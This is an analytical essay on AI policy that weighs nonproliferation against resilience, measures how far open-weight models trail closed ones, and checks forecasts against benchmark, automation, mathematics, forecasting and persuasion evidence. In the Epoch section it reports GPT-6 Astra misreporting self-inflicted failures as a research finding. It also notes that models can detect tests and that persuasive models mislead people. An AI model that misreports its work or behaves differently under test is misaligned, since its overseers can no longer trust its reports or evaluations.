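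### Nonproliferation against resilience

Nonproliferation policy limits how many actors can build or obtain powerful AI. Governments could do this through export controls on chips, licences for building models, or a ban on open-weight models. If only a handful of companies had the most powerful AI, officials could watch all of them. Resilience is the ability of a society or system to absorb harm, limit it and recover. Narayanan and Kapoor think resilience calls for nearly the opposite approach, with many competing developers, open models that anyone can study, and AI in the hands of as many defenders as possible.

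"AI as Normal Technology," an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that compromise cannot resolve the conflict between preparing for superintelligence and preparing for milder AI risks. Transparency rules help with both. But a licensing system that keeps a superintelligence in few hands also reduces competition, and an open model that helps a school defend itself could be one that nobody can control. A halfway policy might combine the faults of both approaches. For example, strict licences could weaken competition among American companies while foreign open models kept spreading the same abilities.

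Concentration also creates single points of failure. In the 2000s, worms spread quickly because so many computers ran Microsoft Windows and shared its flaws. If most hospitals and banks relied on the same two or three AI models, one flaw could affect them all. A thief who stole a model's weights, or a researcher who found a much cheaper way to train one, could also suddenly make the restrictions ineffective, and a society that had relied on them would have few other defences. Only the licensed companies' staff could study the most advanced models closely enough to make them safer.

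Narayanan and Kapoor add that nonproliferation can become a mindset. A developer that distrusts its users may train a model to decide which requests are safe, and then give it their search histories so that it can judge their intentions. The model then has more discretion and more sensitive data, which people who fear superintelligence want to prevent. This is a good argument against designing products that way, but it has less bearing on licences or export controls, which don't require anyone to give a model more discretion.

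Concentration should also worry people who expect the harder scenario. Forethought points out in its work on coups that a small group with sole access to exceptional AI could use it to seize power. Limiting the number of developers might therefore reduce one danger of strong AGI but increase the danger of a coup. Even a government that was certain strong AGI was coming might prefer several closely watched developers to one.

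For now, Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to promote competition (including through open models), make AI widely available for defence, and divide authority among several regulators. They recommend doing this cautiously and being ready to change course if AI doesn't develop as they expect.

A government could easily merge its regulators again or stop subsidising small developers. But it cannot recall an open model, so if it changed its mind, it could restrict only later releases. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, points out that users can also remove an open model's safeguards. This leaves a serious gap in Narayanan and Kapoor's advice, because nobody can reverse the decision that would matter most in the harder scenario.

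The value of chip export controls depends on how soon the important advances in AI come. The International Center for Law and Economics (ICLE) considers two cases. If the advances come soon, a China with fewer advanced chips could not run powerful AI on a large scale, even if it copied the models. If they take ten years or more, China will probably have learned to make its own chips, and the controls will mainly have cost American firms revenue and given China a reason to hurry. A Brookings analysis likewise suggests that loosening the controls may be right if superintelligence is not imminent. Two officials who agree on the facts about chips could therefore recommend opposite policies if they expect the advances at different times.

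### What a costlier mistake does to the odds

In the earlier table of invented losses, preparing for the harder scenario led to a loss of 10 in the milder one. That figure may be reasonable for expert staff and reporting rules, but it is probably too low for restrictions that entrench a few companies and keep useful tools from everyone else. Suppose the loss from such restrictions is 40 instead.

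| | Harder scenario | Milder scenario |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prepare | 40 | 40 |
| Do not prepare | 100 | 0 |

With the new figure, preparing loses 40 in either scenario. Not preparing has an expected loss of 100*p*, where *p* is the chance of the harder scenario, so preparing is better only when *p* is above 40 percent. With the old figure, a one-in-seven chance of the harder scenario was enough to make preparing better.

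The benefit in the harder scenario may be smaller too. Preparation avoided a loss of 60 in the original table, but restrictions that delayed the spread of dangerous AI by only a few months might avoid much less. The next table gives the break-even chance for both cases.

| Cost in the milder scenario | Break-even if preparation avoids a loss of 60 | Break-even if it avoids a loss of 20 |
| --- | --- | --- |
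| 10 | 14% | 33% |
| 20 | 25% | 50% |
| 40 | 40% | 67% |
| 60 | 50% | 75% |

Narayanan and Kapoor think nonproliferation might make catastrophes more likely. If it does, it avoids no loss, and no value of *p* can justify it.

Under minimax regret, which ignores probabilities, the best choice changes at a different point. If the only options are full preparation and none, full preparation is still better, because preparing needlessly now causes a regret of 40 and being caught unprepared causes a regret of 60. That changes only when the regret from preparing needlessly rises above 60. But the modest programme of staff, reporting rules and better defences had a largest regret of only 20, so once it is an option, full preparation is worse as soon as preparing needlessly causes a regret above 20. Using probabilities gives a similar result. When the regret from preparing needlessly is 40, full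 preparation beats the modest programme only if the chance of the harder scenario is above about 66 percent.

These figures are invented, like the earlier ones, but they show why planners should evaluate each measure separately. A package that combined whistleblower protection with a ban on open models might look worthwhile on average because the protection had large benefits and few drawbacks, even though the ban did more harm than good.

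### When is an intervention extraordinary?

Narayanan and Kapoor's exchange with Derek Thompson in May 2026 was largely about which restrictions a government could justify. Thompson wrote that if AI becomes able to improve itself, the first country to reach that point might gain a lasting advantage in global power. He could understand treating AI as normal and letting Nvidia sell powerful chips to China, or treating it as abnormal and letting the government stop companies from selling products it considered too dangerous. He favored treating AI as abnormal.

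In their reply for Knight Columbia, Kapoor and Narayanan complained that Thompson had not said which restrictions would follow. They proposed three marks of an extraordinary intervention: it acts on expected harm, restricts people who are not directly responsible, and bypasses normal procedure. The June letter to Anthropic later had all three. The more of these a measure has, the stronger its justification should be, and precaution is harder to justify when a less restrictive measure could address the same risk.

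Bypassing normal procedure is the most useful of the three marks, because the other two also fit much ordinary regulation. Drug companies, for example, have to prove that a medicine is safe before they sell it. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves want better screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which would act before an attack and burden companies that have done nothing wrong. They would reply that the marks describe a spectrum and that screening imposes little burden. That is reasonable, but then the size of a policy's burden matters more than the number of marks it has.

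Kapoor and Narayanan also compare AI with nuclear weapons. To limit the spread of those weapons, governments needed a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force. This was at least feasible because a bomb requires enriched uranium or plutonium, which are very hard to make. Kapoor and Narayanan see no comparable bottleneck for AI, since the basic methods are widely known. They add that other powerful digital technologies will follow AI and that governments might demand new controls for each, whereas the nuclear regime did not need rebuilding every few years.

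The comparison with nuclear weapons also supports restrictions in some ways. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that there might be 15 to 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s, and there are nine today. Nonproliferation was expensive and imperfect, but the world is probably safer for it. AI has a physical bottleneck of a kind, because only a few factories can make the most advanced chips. This bottleneck is weaker than the one uranium creates for nuclear weapons, since chips have many legitimate uses and better methods keep reducing the number needed for a given level of capability.

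Kapoor and Narayanan fear that restrictions on AI could escalate. If a government's first controls fail to keep dangerous abilities from spreading, it may go on to license each release, ban open models and limit where AI researchers can travel. They ask supporters of restrictions to say where they would stop. Their own examples show that restrictions do not always escalate. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein proposed making it a crime to publish bomb-making instructions on the internet, but the law Congress eventually passed covered only people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime. However, the terrorism that followed the invention of dynamite contributed to a lasting growth in government surveillance.

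Resilience, the alternative, also has a weakness. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that it requires many agencies to cooperate and that the US government is bad at this. They also note that the federal government has taken no concrete action even on transparency and audits, which both camps support. An official who rejected restrictions in favour of resilience might therefore end up with neither.

### How far behind are open models?

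Kapoor and Narayanan rely heavily on the factual claim that the gap between the best AI and the AI available to anyone is "at most a few months, not years". If so, restrictions on the leading companies can gain only a little time. Several groups measured the gap in 2026, usually by pairing an open model with the closed model it matched and counting the months between their releases.

The research group Epoch AI found an average gap of about three months in October 2025 (*Open-weight models*). Its figure for January to May 2026 was four months, on an index that combines many tests. Epoch AI compares that gap to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

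The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a larger gap when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese open model, in spring 2026. The model seemed about two months behind on the tests DeepSeek had chosen to report, but was about eight months behind on CAISI's tests, some of which were private. It solved 32 percent of a set of difficult hacking puzzles, while GPT-5.5 solved 71 percent. Developers can train a model for well-known tests, intentionally or not, so private tests are probably a better guide.

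Hacking matters most for the argument about misuse. AISI gave models 70 short tasks and asked them to break into simulated company networks. One of these attacks required 32 steps in sequence and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The Chinese open model GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier on the short tasks, but on the long attack it got about as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier.

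| Measured | Ability | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2025, Epoch AI | General | 3 months |
| January to May 2026, Epoch AI | General | 4 months |
| May 2026, CAISI | Five fields, including hacking | 8 months |
| July 2026, AISI | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| October 2026, Epoch AI | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

Kapoor and Narayanan are right that the gap is months, not years, but "at most a few" is too low for hacking, where the latest figure is more than half a year. The trend is unclear. AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Its newer range made the gap seem to be closing in July, but Epoch AI's October figure is near the top of that range. The two groups used different tests, so the difference may mean little.

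The average may also hide sudden changes. In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had recorded, and AISI's July result does not show how soon open models will match them. That summer, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3, a new Chinese model, was still significantly below the latest leading models.

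An open model can be dangerous without matching the best closed one. When Firefox's developers fix a flaw in the browser, they publish the corrected code before most users receive the update. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3, an open model, could use this code to build working attacks on six versions of the browser for about $1,000 each. The attacks would require only one click from the user. Open models had already caught up with closed ones for this purpose, and no restriction on American companies would have helped.

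### What a few months can buy

A short delay can still be valuable if defenders use it. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, agrees with Kapoor and Narayanan that trying to keep powerful AI from spreading is unrealistic and tends towards authoritarian controls. She proposes making the most of "adaptation buffers", which The Cognitive Revolution's *Helen Toner* describes as the time from when an ability is first demonstrated until it is widely accessible. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) similarly argues for adapting society as well as controlling AI, because controls become less feasible as the number of developers grows and also block beneficial uses.

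Suppose defenders repair 20 percent of the remaining vulnerable systems each month. After three months, 51 percent are still vulnerable, and after seven months only 21 percent are, so the four extra months help a lot. If defenders repair only 2 percent a month, the figures are 94 and 87 percent, and the same delay achieves very little. Delay and resilience therefore need not conflict, since a restriction helps most when a society is already repairing its defences quickly.

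The PHP Foundation spent ten weeks on its fix, which is shorter than any of the gaps in the table. But many small organisations were still vulnerable afterwards, and they are also the least likely to get early access to the best models. If a company shares a new model only with banks and large software firms, a school benefits from the delay mainly when those firms fix products the school uses.

Open models can help fill this gap. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems which stop one attack can then stop millions. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the article, calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital cannot. Both may be right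 about different organisations, since a technology company can start using an open model at once, while a hospital may gain more from a few quiet months to adapt its defences.

Kapoor and Narayanan partly accept the value of delay. They write that voluntary testing before release could help defenders prepare, and that restricted access might be useful in the short run. But they object to controls that try to keep dangerous abilities out of reach permanently and have to grow stricter as they fail.

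### Restrictions that reasonable people can accept

Narayanan and Kapoor's objection about legitimacy would remain even if nonproliferation worked. They think a liberal state should not base restrictions on contested beliefs, such as predictions of superintelligence. In 2024 California's governor vetoed a bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest AI models. Some opponents were companies protecting their interests. But Narayanan and Kapoor say that many of the scholars who opposed the bill did so because they thought the government was exceeding its authority for reasons that convinced only people who already shared the supporters' assumptions. They doubt that anyone can quantify this kind of loss of legitimacy, so it would be missing from a loss table.

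One reply is that doing nothing also imposes risks on people without their consent. If a company releases a model that helps someone make a weapon, the victims never agreed to that risk and could reasonably reject a rule that let the company take it, so the principle does not always favour the developer. It still requires a government to give reasons that people outside one camp can accept, and a forecast by that camp is a weak reason.

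A triggered measure, which applies an if-then commitment to law, could provide better grounds for a restriction. The restriction might take effect only after a supervised test in which a model helped novices through the hardest steps of making a biological weapon. People who disagree about the chance of superintelligence might still agree on what such a result would justify. The restriction would be based on an ability the model had shown, although the harm would not yet have happened.

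Triggers also greatly reduce the harm a burdensome restriction does in the milder scenario. Suppose the alarm for the restriction with a loss of 40 goes off 80 percent of the time in the harder scenario and, falsely, 10 percent of the time in the milder one. The expected loss is then 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 100, or 52, in the harder scenario and 0.1 × 40, or 4, in the milder one. Waiting for the alarm is therefore better than doing nothing if the chance of the harder scenario is above about 8 percent, compared with 40 percent for imposing the restriction immediately.

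The calculation assumes that waiting does no harm. If the alarm came so late that the restriction cut the loss only from 100 to 80, the break-even chance would rise to 20 percent. Delay could do more harm with an open model, because people might download it before anyone runs the test. A trigger therefore works best for closed models and before release. It also relies on the test, and a model that can detect tests might never set off the alarm.

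Another option is to make a restriction expire on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. This would partly address the worry about a slippery slope, because supporters would have to make their case again with newer evidence. Such clauses have had mixed results in the United States. Congress banned many semi-automatic weapons for ten years in 1994, and let the ban expire in 2004. The Patriot Act of 2001 set 16 surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. Congress made 14 of them permanent in 2006 and repeatedly extended the other two, which lapsed in 2020. An expiry date guarantees a new debate, but it can also end a useful law for political reasons or fail to end a bad one.

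### Does talk of AGI crowd out other problems?

Some critics object to planning for AGI at all. In 2025 the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, called AGI "the argument to end all other arguments". If a machine will soon solve every problem, almost any harm done now seems acceptable. The institute cites Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who dismissed concern about AI's energy use, arguing that people would not organise themselves to stop climate change anyway, so AI had the best chance of doing it. According to AI Now, such promises attract investors and give governments an excuse to ignore what AI is already doing to workers and citizens. It thinks warnings of catastrophe have a similar effect, because they make AI look all-powerful and encourage a race with China.

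AI Now supported its doubts about AGI by citing a survey in which 76 percent of nearly 500 AI researchers thought scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce it. The survey is from early 2025 and is now weak evidence. The political argument does not depend on the survey, because companies can use talk of AGI to win subsidies whether or not AGI is near.

AI Now identifies a real danger, but mostly where people use AGI as a reason to regulate less. Most measures in the modest programme would give officials more oversight of the same companies. Rules on whistleblowers and disclosure, for example, would help someone investigating a biased hiring tool as well as someone worried about a secret research model. The objection is stronger where resources are scarce. A legislature that spends a session on superintelligence has less time for surveillance or pay, and may not return to them.

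Audrey Watters, who writes about technology in education, rejects both camps. In the November talk *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, Watters (2026) argues that stories of doom give machines all the power, but also that the word "normal" makes AI sound like the next step in progress that nobody can refuse. Drawing on the historian David Noble, Watters points out that company owners and armed forces shaped industrial automation to suit their own interests. This reading of "normal" is somewhat unfair to Narayanan and Kapoor, who explicitly reject the idea that technology determines its own course, and Watters allows that it may be ungenerous.

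Her emphasis on choice does expose a flaw in the loss table, where the chance of the harder scenario is fixed even though companies and governments can change it. Suppose the chance is 20 percent, and a government prepares by funding a national race to build strong AGI first. With the original figures, preparing would reduce the expected loss from 20 to 16. But if the race raised the chance to 35 percent, the expected loss would be 20.5, slightly worse than doing nothing. An agreement that lowered the chance to 10 percent at the same cost would reduce the loss to 13.

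A third group thinks that both camps misunderstand what AI is. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) argue in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* that large models are mainly a way for people to use information that others have gathered, like writing or libraries, rather than intelligent agents. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi compare AI with markets and bureaucracies. A price compresses many facts about supply and demand into one number, a census compresses a population into categories, and a language model compresses a vast body of text. Each loses detail, which tends to hurt people in unusual situations. For example, a model that performs well on average may work badly for small groups that rarely appear in its training data.

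Farrell's *Understanding AI as a social technology* adds that Narayanan and Kapoor, as computer scientists, have few specific arguments about AI's social and political consequences. On this view, planners should ask who gains and loses power when a welfare office adopts AI, and they need social scientists to answer. Farrell and Shalizi also give an example of how expecting AGI can do damage in a milder scenario. Claims about AGI were apparently one influence on the Trump administration's deep cuts to the federal bureaucracy. An agency that dismisses its experts because it expects machines to replace them soon will lack expertise it still needs if the machines are late, and the dismissals leave it no better prepared for strong AGI even if its forecast is right.

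This is a valuable account of harms that both camps tend to neglect, but it does not rule out the harder scenario. Although AI models learn from human text, testers now see them carry out long chains of hacking steps without help. A system does not need humanlike intentions to do harm that nobody can easily stop. Farrell and Shalizi's own comparison with markets suggests this, since markets can crash even though no one wants them to.

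### People who expect to be replaced

Individuals face a similar choice when they plan their careers. In his July 2026 keynote, Narayanan described people in Silicon Valley who expect AI to replace nearly all work within a few years. They try to get rich before their skills lose value and they fall into what a popular joke calls the "permanent underclass". If AI instead makes skilled people more productive, Narayanan said, they will have wasted perhaps the best time in history to develop those skills.

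The opposite mistake is also expensive, because someone could spend ten years and a great deal of borrowed money training for a profession that then disappears. Narayanan's warning is more persuasive for skills that people can learn in months and use immediately, such as supervising AI agents, because people benefit from them before anyone knows which scenario is coming. Saving money is useful either way, and people can do it without giving up on learning.

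People considering long training have fewer ways to hedge than governments do. A government can draft a restriction and apply it only if a set condition is met, but a student cannot wait until it is clear that hospitals still need surgeons and then become one that year. If mistaken forecasts deter many students, patients will suffer too, because the shortage of surgeons will last as long as it takes to train new ones.

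## What would show which kind of future is coming?

Students and governments would choose better if they knew which scenario was coming before they had to commit. The two camps have put some forecasts in writing, which can be checked against what has happened since. Most of these forecasts are joint, so a failed one counts against both sides, though not always equally. In July 2025, members of both camps spent two days at a workshop looking for near-term questions on which they strongly disagreed. They were surprised to find none, according to a note to their joint essay in Asterisk.

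### Benchmarks

In the joint essay of November 2025, both camps thought it "possible" that by 2027 or 2028 AI would match or beat human experts on every benchmark in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. They thought one system might do this without special tuning for each test. They said AI might do as well even on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test whose full version came out in March 2026.

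ARC-AGI-3 puts an AI system into small, game-like environments without telling it the rules or the goal. The system has to explore, work out the goal, and plan how to reach it. People can solve all of the environments, but leading models scored under 1 percent at launch. The September scores below come from *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, and the November scores come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

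| Date | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March 2026 | Leading models | Under 1% | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

The two setups differ in what the model can remember. In the standard setup, it carries forward only the notes it saves. The adapted setup also preserves its hidden reasoning from one move to the next and compresses long conversations. The standard setup is better for comparing companies, but the forecast was about what an AI system can do, and any system people would use includes memory. So for this test, the forecast seems to have come true at least a year early. GPT-6 Astra also needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels.

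AI models still score well below the maximum on some other benchmarks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, but only 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can carry out long tasks on an ordinary computer. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* finds that the model set a record in mathematics but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering.

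The camps disagreed about what high scores would mean. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that a model could beat people on a programming benchmark and still be unable to replace programmers. They also wrote that people would outperform AI at many jobs for at least 50 years. The *AI 2027* team accepted that there was a gap between scores and usefulness but thought it was smaller. When GPT-6 Astra came out, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry, took a view closer to Narayanan and Kapoor's. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he called the model impressive but expected "loads of problems" with open-ended real-world tasks.

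### AI at Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI, which maintains several of these benchmarks, has tested for that gap using its own work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the first full round, in which six models attempted 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Staff graded the results by the standards they apply to each other's work. A score of 100 percent on a task would mean that Epoch AI could hand that task over to AI.

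*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 percent. They did better on clearly defined work, such as coding, than on work that needed judgement. In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to run a small experiment on other models. It set the limit on answer length so low that 22 percent of runs produced no answer, then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

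In November, Epoch AI repeated the test with newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models met the standard for an employee on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra again averaged 65 percent. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points more, though the two are roughly level on Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores.

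Two models with nearly equal benchmark scores differed so much at real work that the result supports Narayanan and Kapoor on the gap between benchmarks and real work. It gives less support to the idea that the gap will last. If the two rounds are comparable, the best score rose from 65 to 82 percent in about a month. Epoch AI had also removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that task in its daily work. A test that drops every task AI has mastered will always show AI failing, so the number of tasks removed each year may be more informative than the average score.

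### Everyday tasks

The second joint forecast runs to the end of 2029, so nobody can score it yet. The two camps said none of them would be very surprised if AI still couldn't book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website by then as reliably as a human travel agent, who might choose an inconvenient departure time but wouldn't book a flight to London by mistake and then lie about it.

OpenAI's announcement shows GPT-6 Astra filling in a tax return and arranging an appointment at a motor vehicle office. Such demonstrations do not show how often the model fails. Even if an agent makes 100 bookings without a mistake, its true failure rate could still be 3 percent, because an agent with that rate has about a 5 percent chance of a perfect run (0.97^100). To rule out a failure rate above one in 1,000 with the same confidence, a tester needs about 3,000 perfect bookings in a row. A paper whose coauthors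 include Kapoor and Narayanan proposes measuring reliability separately from accuracy, according to Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2026).

The kinds of failure that remain may also be changing. The business professor Ethan Mollick tried Claude Fable 5.2 before its release and found it "almost" AGI, by which he meant AI as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. He writes in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) that it still falls well behind people in important areas, but that simple errors and hallucinations are no longer the main reason. This is one skilled user's impression, and someone who used the model to book a thousand flights might have a different one.

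A footnote to the joint essay contains one of the few disagreements between the camps that involve a timeline. The *AI 2027* team thought developers would plausibly fix these flaws within five years and probably within ten, while Narayanan and Kapoor expected it to take much longer. If agents can be trusted with ordinary errands by 2030, that will be evidence for the *AI 2027* team's view.

### New science

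The joint essay also says that in early 2029 AI systems "will not be able to independently discover new science", a forecast that already looks too cautious for mathematics.

On 4 December 2026, OpenAI posted six papers in which an internal model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The conjecture held that any space with the same topology as the four-dimensional sphere must match it smoothly, which roughly means without creases or corners. The papers construct "exotic" spheres that match the ordinary sphere continuously but not smoothly. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that Lean, a program that checks every logical step of a proof, accepted the central theorem.

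Two months earlier, the computer scientists Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams had published a refutation of the 3SUM hypothesis, developed from a proof by an internal Anthropic model. The 3SUM problem is to determine whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. Known methods took about *n*² steps for a list of *n* numbers, and theorists had assumed that no method could lower the exponent. The new method lowers it to 1.9992. For a billion numbers, that saves less than 2 percent of the steps, so programmers will hardly notice the difference even if each step is as quick as before. The result matters more to theorists, who had relied on the hypothesis to argue that many other problems were hard.

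AI made these discoveries with some help from people, who had posed both problems and, in the Poincaré case, built some of the tools. In *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, Morrison (2026), a former research mathematician, points out that one of OpenAI's two proofs follows a programme that Morrison had helped to develop. The proof uses "lasagna modules", which Morrison and two colleagues had defined to study four-dimensional spaces. In the 3SUM case, Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened the model's proof. Faisal credits a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, to Levent Alpöge working with Claude.

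But human mathematicians also solve problems that other people posed, with tools that other people made, so hardly any of them would qualify if "independently" meant without such help. By the usual standard, AI discovered important new mathematics more than two years before the date in the forecast. A stricter test might require AI to find the problem and invent the tools as well. ARC Prize plans to measure something like this in ARC-AGI-4, due in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas.

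The failure counts somewhat more against Narayanan and Kapoor than against the *AI 2027* team, which had "only barely" agreed with this part of the essay because one member's median date for strong AGI was already 2030.

### From mathematics to fields that need experiments

Mathematics suits AI unusually well because a computer can check a proof. After a failed attempt, a model can try again without waiting for anyone. If checking a proof takes one minute and a biology experiment takes two weeks, an AI system can complete about 525,000 rounds of trial and error a year in mathematics, compared with 26 in biology.

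A laboratory can partly make up for this by testing many ideas in each round. In November, OpenAI published results for proteins that GPT-6.2 helped design. Linford (2026), in *OpenAI protein designs cross a threshold from prompt to lab*, reports that 35 of the 322 proteins tested, or about 11 percent, attached to their targets. Specialised biology models helped supply the sequences and choose the candidates. This is progress in a field that has no proof checker. But attaching to a target is only an early step towards a medicine, and later steps include patient trials, which take years however many candidates a model can suggest.

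AI research lies somewhere in between, since some experiments take minutes and the largest training runs take months. The proofs of 2026 are therefore better evidence that AI could speed up its own development than that it will soon transform medicine. They don't establish that AI could speed up its own development, because a laboratory also has to decide which experiments to run with its limited computing power. In Epoch AI's November test, models tended to reuse existing ideas, rely on their first attempts and miss the most important findings.

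### Forecasting and persuasion

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially in teams, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They argued that AI can easily beat people only where human limits matter a great deal, as in chess, where speed is decisive. Elections depend so much on chance that skilled human forecasters may already be nearly as accurate as anyone can be.

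The most direct test of the first prediction is *ForecastBench*, which Karger, Bastani and colleagues introduced in 2024. It tests models and people on events that have not happened yet, so nobody can have learned the answers in advance. Forecasts are graded by the Brier score, the average of (*f* − *o*)², where *f* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and always forecasting 50 percent gives a score of 0.25.

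In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the test, reported scores of 0.081 for superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier tournaments) and 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5. If every forecast missed by the same amount, those scores would mean errors of about 28 and 32 percentage points. From its trend line, the institute estimated that AI would match superforecasters in about November 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028.

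On those figures, the prediction still held in late 2025, although models have improved a great deal since then. Models could match the superforecasters without refuting it, because Narayanan and Kapoor said only that AI would not do meaningfully better. A better test is whether the models' scores level off near the superforecasters' score, as they should if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about chance, or keep falling below it. *ForecastBench* also includes questions on topics such as share prices and the weather, so a fair test would count only the geopolitical ones.

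The evidence on persuasion is less favourable to Narayanan and Kapoor. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which 19 language models discussed 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Training a model to be persuasive increased its effect by up to 51 percent, and the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. But much of the evidence, including this study, concerns opinions, which people can change without giving anything up. Narayanan and Kapoor had already raised this problem with an earlier study, in which the largest sacrifice was giving a £20 bonus to charity, something people often do anyway.

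*Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing self-interest. Some of its roughly 1,200 participants answered quiz questions for money while a persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another person, tried to steer them towards a right or wrong answer. The human persuaders earned a bonus for succeeding. When the persuader pushed wrong answers, Claude reduced people's accuracy by about 15 percentage points and human persuaders reduced it by about 8, so people lost more money when the persuader was Claude.

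This is probably the best evidence against the prediction, but it doesn't refute it. The human persuaders were ordinary participants, not trained salespeople or con artists, and the sums were small. The persuaders also misled the quiz-takers about a fact, so the quiz-takers didn't know they were acting against their own interests. Persuading people to do something they know is harmful may be much harder. But fraudsters also rely mostly on deception, so a bank would still have reason to worry.

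### What makes evidence count

An observation helps distinguish between two scenarios only if it is more likely in one than in the other. Suppose a planner gives the harder scenario a 10 percent chance and the milder one 90 percent. The planner then sees an event that had a 60 percent chance of happening in the harder scenario and a 20 percent chance in the milder one. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the harder scenario rises to (0.1 × 0.6)/(0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.2), or 25 percent. If the event had been equally likely in both scenarios, the probability would have stayed at 10 percent.

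High benchmark scores do little to show which future is coming, since both camps expected them. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) sum up their thesis by saying that a long causal chain lies between an ability and its effect on society, with many points at which people can intervene. They warned readers not to treat disappointment with GPT-5 as support for their view, so treating the proofs of 2026 as a refutation would be inconsistent.

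This makes the thesis hard to test. They call it a very weak claim, and nearly any event is compatible with a long enough chain. It becomes testable only when someone specifies how long the chain is, as they roughly do by predicting "decades".

Narayanan and Kapoor also observe that abilities are easier to forecast than social effects. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, later part of the *AI 2027* team, published *What 2026 looks like*. They call its technical predictions "eerily accurate" but say that its predictions about society mostly pointed in the wrong direction, which Kokotajlo conceded. Planners could therefore easily track the wrong trends, because those that are easiest to predict and measure are the least informative about what will happen outside the laboratory.

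### Indicators that would separate the scenarios

At the end of the joint essay, the two camps said they were working together on metrics to show which future was coming. They do not seem to have published any by early December 2026. The table lists four candidate metrics and the result each side would probably expect.

| Indicator | If the normal technology view is right | If the abnormal technology view is right |
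| --- | --- | --- |
| Unsupervised AI work where mistakes are costly | Grows slowly, one sector at a time | Grows quickly in many sectors at once |
| Time from ability to widespread use | Stays at years or decades | Shrinks to months, as AI does the adapting |
| Paid projects AI can finish alone | Rises, while people move to other work | Rises, and demand for people soon falls |
| AI research done without people | Rises gradually, as other bottlenecks limit progress | Nears 100%, and progress accelerates |

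Unsupervised work is a good test because Narayanan and Kapoor made a clear prediction about it. They expect a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI, mainly because poorly controlled AI will make too many mistakes to be profitable. But counting human supervisors could mislead because, as they warn, a person who has to approve every decision may start approving them without checking. Better measures would be how often reviewers overrule the AI and how long they spend on each case. The price insurers charge to cover unsupervised AI would also be informative, since an insurer loses money if it misjudges the risk.

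The Remote Labor Index already measures how well AI agents do paid projects. It tests them on real freelance jobs, such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and human judges decide whether each result is at least as good as a professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects when the index was released and that Claude Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8 percent. The rise took place from October 2025 to July 2026, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026).

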